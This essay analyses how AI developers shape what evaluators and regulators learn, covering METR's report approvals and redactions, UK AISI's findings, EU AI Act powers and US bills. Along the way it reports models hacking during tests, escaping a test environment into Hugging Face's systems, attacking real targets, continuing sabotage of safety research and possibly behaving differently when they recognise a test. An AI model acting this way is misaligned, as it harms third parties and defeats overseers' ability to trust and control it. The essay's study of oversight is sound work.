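METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 opened with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR added that this was not true of any other report then on its website. It put similar notices at the top of its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

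METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI about the company's review and approval of the report. The review was meant to protect confidential information and would not extend to conclusions about safety. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

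Companies' control over METR's publications has varied from project to project.

| METR's project | Evidence from the company | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Model, its reasoning and checklist answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Most capable internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | No approval of the public report, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently |
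| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Model with and without guardrails, and its reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | Internal version of the Risk Report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
| Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

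Anthropic did not use its veto in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions and that the reviewers changed minor wording and a point of method but none of their conclusions. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked from the Risk Report alone.

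By then Anthropic had begun to offer much closer access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reported that six METR staff had received nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over the risk analysis they published.

Closer access brought heavier redaction in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. That reason is plausible, and METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But the more confidential material evaluators see, the more of their reasoning a company can legitimately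 remove. Evidence that was hard information for METR therefore reached the public as soft information, a conclusion that readers could not check.

The notice about redactions is still useful because readers know that something is missing, whereas the regulator in Dye's model of disclosure cannot tell whether anything is. But readers cannot safely assume that the redacted material makes the risk look larger, because a company would protect a trade secret even if it made the risk look smaller. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

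### Whether testers have softened their reports

UK AISI's handling of the July incident is strong evidence against a general habit of softening findings. Its August report on unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was awkward for the institute as well as for the companies. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the models to stay off the internet.

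In October, seven weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, the institute published a fuller account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). It reported that Mythos 5 attacked just as often in the recreated scenario when researchers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. It also found similar problems in other companies' models. Anthropic published its own assessment the same day and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so it is unlikely that the company wanted a gentler account from the institute.

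UK AISI had criticised Anthropic's models in less dramatic cases too. In one kind of test, a model finds sabotage of safety research already under way and can either continue it or stop. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, though neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started any unprompted. It added that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised the test. That caveat weakens the reassuring result more than the critical one, so a tester that wanted to please Anthropic would have had reason to leave it out.

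METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's November finding with public appeals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

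The October review still gives some cause for concern. Anthropic left certain examples out of the public Risk Report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version, including an official without special access, would probably have been too confident in the monitoring. METR was able to correct that impression only because Anthropic showed it the examples and then let it publish.

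The most direct evidence of softening comes from METR itself. In the Frontier Risk Report, it acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It had given companies the option to leave silently, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it had also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.

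METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might drop a claim it could not defend even if it had no relationship to protect. Still, METR's account is better evidence than the Federal Reserve examiner's worry about discouraging Goldman Sachs, because METR described what it did as well as what it feared. The effect appears to have been small, and mostly on how hard METR pressed and which comparisons it made. An evaluator with no other source of information has the most to lose from a critical report. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers let it use their models for free, and it also needs this access for research and engineering, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Losing a developer's goodwill could therefore harm that work as well as the evaluation in question.

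None of this establishes informational capture of a government. METR does not make government decisions, and no source shows that a regulator acted differently because METR had left something out.

### What published reports cannot reveal

Candid reports do not prove that testers are candid in general, because the reports that would show otherwise may not exist. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 assessments and find a serious problem in eight. If the developers silently withdraw from four of those eight, the public will see 16 reports, and only 25 percent of them will describe a serious problem, compared with 40 percent of all assessments. Every published report would be accurate, but readers could not distinguish this case from one in which evaluators carried out only 16 assessments and nobody withdrew. METR's pilot named four participating companies. A fifth could have joined and left without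 readers learning of it, though nothing suggests that one did.

Omitted tests are harder to detect than softened wording. If a tester avoids a question because it expects an unwelcome answer, its report contains no sentence on the subject for a critic to examine. The tester may also have skipped the question for a good reason, such as a shortage of time or staff, and a reader can't tell which reason applied. It helps to list the evidence a company supplied, as METR (2026) does in its review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment for Opus 4.6, but that list doesn't include what METR might have asked for and didn't.

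Delays in publication are also hard to interpret. In September 2025 CAISI and OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Testers are right to keep a weakness secret until the developer has fixed it. But if they publish only after a fix, the public will hear mostly about problems that developers were able and willing to fix.

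Comparing reports on developers that granted access with reports on those that did not would not by itself show whether access softens findings. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them written in partnership with developers. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test without permission. CAISI also published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. If these reports were harsher than those on American models, access might explain it, but so might the models' quality or, in CAISI's case, the US government's interest in a rival's weaknesses.

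Interviews can reveal behaviour that leaves no written record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture US regulation. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too much over others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews in which it came up, out of 17 |
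|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Managing information is the channel closest to informational capture, and it came up in about half of the interviews. The tallies count how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a decision. An expert may mention lobbying because it is easy to see, and overlook a question that was never asked because nobody heard about it. The sample was also small and confined to US policy, and the interviews took place before most of the testing agreements and disputes of 2025 and 2026.

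## Ways to reduce dependence and what each costs

No remedy addresses every mechanism through which firms shape what regulators know. Extra staff won't find a test result that a firm has hidden, and a legal right to see all results won't help officials who can't interpret them. Some remedies also weaken one mechanism but strengthen another. For instance, limiting the length of submissions reduces overload but gives firms a good excuse for leaving out information.

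### More expertise inside the regulator

A regulator with its own specialists can do its own studies and judge the firm's, so expertise helps against both soft capture and complexity. Expertise also improves the firm's submissions, even if the regulator never does a study. In the worked example of soft capture, raising the regulator's potential accuracy from 70 to 75 percent was worth 0.35 to the principal, three and a half times the cost of a study.

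Some bodies that oversee AI have few such specialists. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers were about to take effect in summer 2026.

CAISI has only $10 million a year. If half of that went on computing power and each tester cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, it could employ about 16 testers, or three for each of the roughly five frontier developers. It could offer higher salaries to compete with those developers, but could then afford fewer people. It could also borrow the developers' own staff, who would know the technology well but might hope to go back.

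The US government also has expertise outside CAISI. According to the legal research group LawAI, the executive order of June 2026 put the National Security Agency in charge of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. An intelligence agency probably has more hacking experts than CAISI could hire, but is less likely to publish what they find.

Understaffing can also make a legal requirement ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

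A regulator with enough testing capacity for an average year may still have too little when several models arrive at once. Two teams that each need four weeks per model could test 26 models a year. But if four models arrived in the same week with a 30-day deadline, two would go on sale untested. Releases do come in clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026.

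### Other informed parties

A regulator can also learn from people who disagree with the firm. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between interested parties can bring out the truth even if the decision-maker is credulous. Suppose a firm has run three tests, two reassuring and one alarming, and a consumer group has all the results. The firm shows the regulator the reassuring results, and the consumer group, which wants a stricter rule, shows it the alarming one. The regulator then has all the evidence, even if it believes whatever it is shown and doesn't know what either side wants.

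This can work even if both sides are self-interested. But whenever the regulator is about to make a decision it would not make with all the facts, at least one party must prefer the fully informed decision and be able to prove the facts that support it. The evidence therefore has to be hard information, and someone other than the firm has to hold it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet when the evidence comes from inside a company. Suppose each outside group has a 20 percent chance of learning about an alarming result, and would tell the regulator if it did. If the groups learn things independently, the regulator's chance of hearing about the result rises to 49 percent with three groups and 89 percent with ten. If all ten rely on the same access from the same developer, the chance may be little better than with one.

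Regulators can consult a developer's rivals, who know the technology and may gain by exposing its faults. But the developers might all keep quiet about a danger their models share, because a rule against it would burden them all. Their advice is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding how strict the rules should be.

A company's own employees may be better informed than any outside group. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. These cost little compared with a testing laboratory, but the AI Office needs people to check the submissions, and an employee who reports a problem may be mistaken or have a grudge.

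Outside groups need money as well as access. Wagner's work on information overload suggests that many would drop out of a long technical dispute, so a government that wants informed opposition to industry may have to pay for it. The government would then have to choose which groups to fund, and firms would have a reason to lobby over that choice too.

### Rules that are simple to check

A firm can't gain by skewing an estimate if the rule doesn't depend on it. The Basel Committee's 2017 bank standards reduce this dependence. A bank that uses its own risk models must still hold at least 72.5 percent of the capital that standard formulas would require. If the formulas give €100 million and the bank's models give €50 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million, and lowering its own estimate further would not reduce that amount.

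Simple rules are cruder. Suppose a safe loan should require €4 of capital and a risky one €12, but the rule sets €8 for both. The bank has no reason to misreport the risk, but it now has a reason to make more risky loans, because they earn more interest for the same capital. This problem may or may not be smaller than the misreporting it replaces.

Lawmakers face the same choice when they define which advanced AI models a law covers. Many laws use a threshold based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, largely followed recent state laws in setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An official can check that figure much more easily than a claim that a model is harmless.

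Ball (2025) objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that such thresholds go out of date. Several missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. Ball would rather regulate the companies that build frontier models than the individual models. Companies are easy to identify, but enforcing a rule that covers everything a company does takes more judgement, and regulators would again need information to exercise it.

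Limiting what firms may submit would deal with overload more directly. An agency could accept only 50 pages of argument, as appeal courts do, and have firms put the data in an indexed appendix. Each firm would then choose which findings went into the 50 pages. The agency could reduce that freedom by requiring a standard form on which every firm answers the same questions, including how many tests it ran and how many went badly. The form would still not cover dangers its designers had not thought of.

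### Published terms of access

A tester can publish the conditions under which it worked, as METR often does. A full account would include the version tested, the dates, any information or access the developer refused, and whether the developer could edit or block the report. Publishing this helps readers judge how much weight to put on the results, but it doesn't give the tester more access.

Publishing refusals would work best if testers also announced each assessment when it began, so that the public could see when a developer withdrew. A public list would remove doubt about whether an assessment took place, the kind of doubt that protects silent firms in Dye's model, but it would not show what the assessment found. Medical journals began to demand something similar in 2005, when they required clinical trials to be registered before the first patient enrolled in order to be published.

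A record of refusals might also encourage testers to ask for more. If the inspectorate at the chemical plant had to publish its requests every year, other engineers could see that the maintenance logs were missing from the list and ask why.

A developer may prefer a tester that publishes less. If only one tester insists on disclosure, the developer could give access to a different one instead, so the terms would have to apply to all testers. Where a detail has to stay secret, a short public notice that something has been left out would usually be enough, although it may make a harmless trade secret look sinister.

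### The European Union's legal right to test

Published terms can reveal a refusal but cannot prevent one. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a group of organisations argued that the companies' voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted independent audits to be mandatory.

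The EU already has such compulsory powers. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that took effect on that date. The most important for informational capture are in Articles 91 to 93.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
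| 91 | Demand technical documents and other information | When it needs them to assess whether the developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk" |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; for measures against a systemic risk, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |

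A systemic risk is one that comes with the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, which partly makes up for having a unit of only 36 people. The AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands information or access. If the talks fail, the Commission can still demand them.

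A developer that refuses access, ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. But the deterrent is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 5 percent, the expected cost of hiding a result is at most €75 million, which could be less than the cost of delaying a major release. The fine is therefore a stronger deterrent against an open refusal, which the AI Office is bound to notice, than against an incomplete answer.

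Within weeks, the AI Office used its power to request information from developers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, says the office had been very cooperative until then. It is less clear whether the office has used Article 92 to compel access to a model.

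When a journalist asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such a threat may make developers more forthcoming, but it doesn't show that the Commission knows enough to decide when a recall is justified.

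How early the Commission can act is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes a power to evaluate models before release, but the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore dispute a demand to evaluate a model it had not yet offered in Europe. Mythos 5.1 would have been a difficult case because Anthropic at first supplied it only to US organisations. Because the Commission's legal right is tied to the European market, it has little power over a developer that is willing to stay out of that market.

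Regulators also need to know that something has happened before they can request information about it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, but they would not have helped much, since EU officials could not have requested documents about an incident they had never heard of. Only a duty on companies to report incidents solves this problem.

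### What US bills and state laws would add

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would examine the models. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027, but these deal with reports and audits and do not give the government models to test.

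| Bill or law | Who examines the developer | Main access or information |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal or outside use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Evidence for approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Independent verification organisations, for the largest developers | Unredacted records and assessments at any time |
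| New York RAISE Act | No annual independent audit | Published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | Published safety framework |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in giving the government its own information. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Evaluators working inside a company can hear about problems before anyone writes them down, and they would see models the company uses only internally. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the aim was for safety never to depend "on a company's promise".

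Evaluators stationed inside a company may go easy on it to keep its staff talking, as New York Fed examiners at Goldman Sachs were tempted to do. Evaluators who see the same engineers every day may also come to share the engineers' outlook. The government could move evaluators between companies every year or two, but each newcomer would spend months learning how the company worked and would depend on its staff even more during that time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

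The other two bills rely on private verifiers. In September, Schiff (2026) called for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" in every AI company, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and later introduced the MONITOR Act. Private organisations can pay more than a government agency and may grow faster. But if the developer hires and pays the verifiers, they have a reason to be lenient, as did the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

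The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office (2026) says the government would license the verifiers, and Congress's auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. By contrast, auditors under September's voluntary accord report to the company's board. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire these auditors.

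The bills also differ in what happens if the government learns nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so it would lose sales by staying silent. This resembles the sceptical regulator in Milgrom's model, who assumes the worst about a firm that shows no evidence. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the developer could release its model once the deadline passed, so it would have less reason to help the testers finish. With the stricter default, however, a slow or understaffed regulator would hold back useful models as well as dangerous ones.

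Officials can already hold back models without a licensing law. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this practice. Written criteria would help because a developer that doesn't know what evidence would satisfy officials may put its effort into pleasing them instead.

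The state laws would give outsiders some information that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding requirements of this kind, but none of the three current federal bills overrides stronger state laws.

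### What firms might stop volunteering

The main argument against forcing firms to share information is that they may hand over only what the law names. A regulator who demanded "all results of hacking tests" would not learn that an engineer suspected the tests were too easy. A law that applied to every developer would probably also require less access than Anthropic chose to give METR's staff.

Suppose three developers each voluntarily provide 90 percent of what a tester needs, a fourth provides 40 percent and a fifth provides nothing. The average is 62 percent. If a law led all five to provide exactly 60 percent, the average would fall slightly, but the tester would gain access to the fifth developer. Whether this is an improvement depends on which developers pose the most danger, and a developer that refuses all access might well be the one that most needs testing. The law could also set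 60 percent as a minimum and let the first three offer more, though they might see less reason to do so once cooperation no longer set them apart.

*Seeking Truth for Power* (2004), by Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson, examines how regulators obtain information. According to Tai's summary in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, it describes an exchange in which industry gives up information and gets a more favourable policy. A regulator that refuses every such exchange may receive less information.

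Firms already hold some information, but Tai argues that they will pay for new studies only if the results might change a decision. Shielding officials from all influence therefore removes the reason to do the research. Tai instead proposes that the regulator start out stricter than the public would want, so that firms still have a reason to do research and their influence moves the rule back to about the right place.

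In a hypothetical example, the best rule is equally likely to be 12 points stricter or 12 points looser than the regulator's first guess. Industry can find out which, but will do so only if it can influence the rule. Its influence always makes the final rule 8 points too loose.

| Type of regulator | Final error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to industry | 12 points either way | 144 |
| Open, with no leaning of its own | 8 points too loose | 64 |
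| Open, starts 8 points too strict | None | 0 |
| Open, starts 13 points too strict | 5 points too strict | 25 |

The starting bias can help without being exactly right. But if industry could pull the rule by 15 points, an open regulator with no leaning would have a squared error of 225, and the public would do better with a closed one. The remedy also relies on politicians, whom industry lobbies too, to choose strict officials.

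Tai supports the idea with three case studies. One concerns a 1984 US hazardous waste law that contained "hammers", strict default rules that would apply if the EPA failed to write its own by a deadline. Companies that disliked the default had a reason to help the agency write something better. In this case and two involving financial regulators, Tai finds that when the starting position was further from what industry wanted, industry provided more information and the final rules were stricter. The cases were chosen to illustrate the idea, and three of them can't show how often it holds.

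A government can get information from industry without accepting every kind of influence. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* distinguishes efforts that only win an official over from those that also reduce uncertainty about the right policy. A rule could forbid the first kind, such as expensive dinners, and still allow a company to present new data. In practice the two often come together, as when a company presents its data over dinner.

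A sceptical official can also obtain better evidence than a politician who is easier to persuade. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, illustrates this with drug approval. Suppose a new drug has an even chance of working, and Congress values correctly rejecting a bad drug at 3 and correctly approving a good one at 2. Congress would then approve the drug only after a favourable study that is at least 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent, accurate. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) values the two outcomes at 4 and 1, it would require at least 80 percent accuracy.

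The company earns 10 if the regulator approves a good drug and 6 if it approves a bad one, which the company can sell until patients sue. More accurate studies cost more, so the company runs the cheapest study that could win approval.

| Accuracy demanded | Cost of the study | Company's expected profit | Value of the outcome to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (Congress) | 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 80% (FDA) | 3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
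| 95% (stricter agency) | 6 | No study, because it would lose 1.1 | 1.5 |

In the model, Congress gains nothing from a study that only just satisfies it, because rejecting every drug would give it the same payoff of 1.5. It does better by leaving the decision to the FDA, as long as the agency doesn't demand so much that the company gives up. The model therefore supports having strict regulators, but not ones so strict that companies don't try to persuade them.

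Tai also concludes that ethics rules may protect a strict agency better than more transparency would. If Congress can see the company's study and overrule the FDA, the company only has to satisfy Congress. This argument against letting politicians reopen each decision has less force against publishing the terms of access, which needn't give anyone a new chance to overrule the tester.

The best-known example of a regulator getting information by promising leniency is in aviation. Under the US programme that Reiss discusses, pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before passing the reports on. The Federal Aviation Administration waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

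The FAA's promise to waive fines for people who report their mistakes has brought in hundreds of thousands of reports, which suggests that many people will disclose mistakes if it is safe to do so. But the promise works only because the FAA can otherwise punish them, so the programme is poor evidence that voluntary reporting can replace legal powers. The drawback is that some violations go unpunished. The people who report are also mostly individuals protecting their own licences, and a waived fine may not be enough to persuade a company to disclose a bad test result that threatens its sales. The FAA did not learn of Boeing's simulator result through the programme before the crashes.

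Ball proposes a larger reward. AI developers could choose to join a scheme in which government-approved private bodies check whether they meet a high standard of care. In return, courts could not hold them liable for customers' misuse of their models. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose this protection, which gives it a reason to stay. The drawback is that people harmed by such misuse could no longer sue the developer. Developers might also look for the most lenient checker. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would need officials who could tell a lenient checker from an efficient one.

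### What only the developer can explain

A tester with a legal right to access a model would still need help to set it up well, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If only one of 20 reasonable test setups reveals a dangerous ability, a tester with time to try three at random has a 15 percent chance of finding it, while the developer's engineers may already know which setup to use.

Giving regulators the source code does not remove their dependence on the developer, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. The developer's internal documents help more, because they show what the developer tried and what worried its staff. But a tester has to know which documents to request, and staff who expect an official to read their notes may write fewer of them.

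The EU's fines for misleading answers make it riskier for a developer to give a false explanation, but they work less well against a vague or incomplete one. If a company says it "found no evidence" of a problem, the AI Office would have to show that someone at the company had found some. Whistleblowers could help, as could former employees hired by a regulator.

Testers can check some of a developer's explanations by predicting what would happen if they were true and testing the prediction. UK AISI did this when it tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked real targets only because it believed they were simulated. The institute needed access to the model and people who could design the experiment, but it did not have to take the developer's word. Explanations about training are much harder to check this way, because repeating a frontier model's training would cost more than CAISI's entire annual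 budget.
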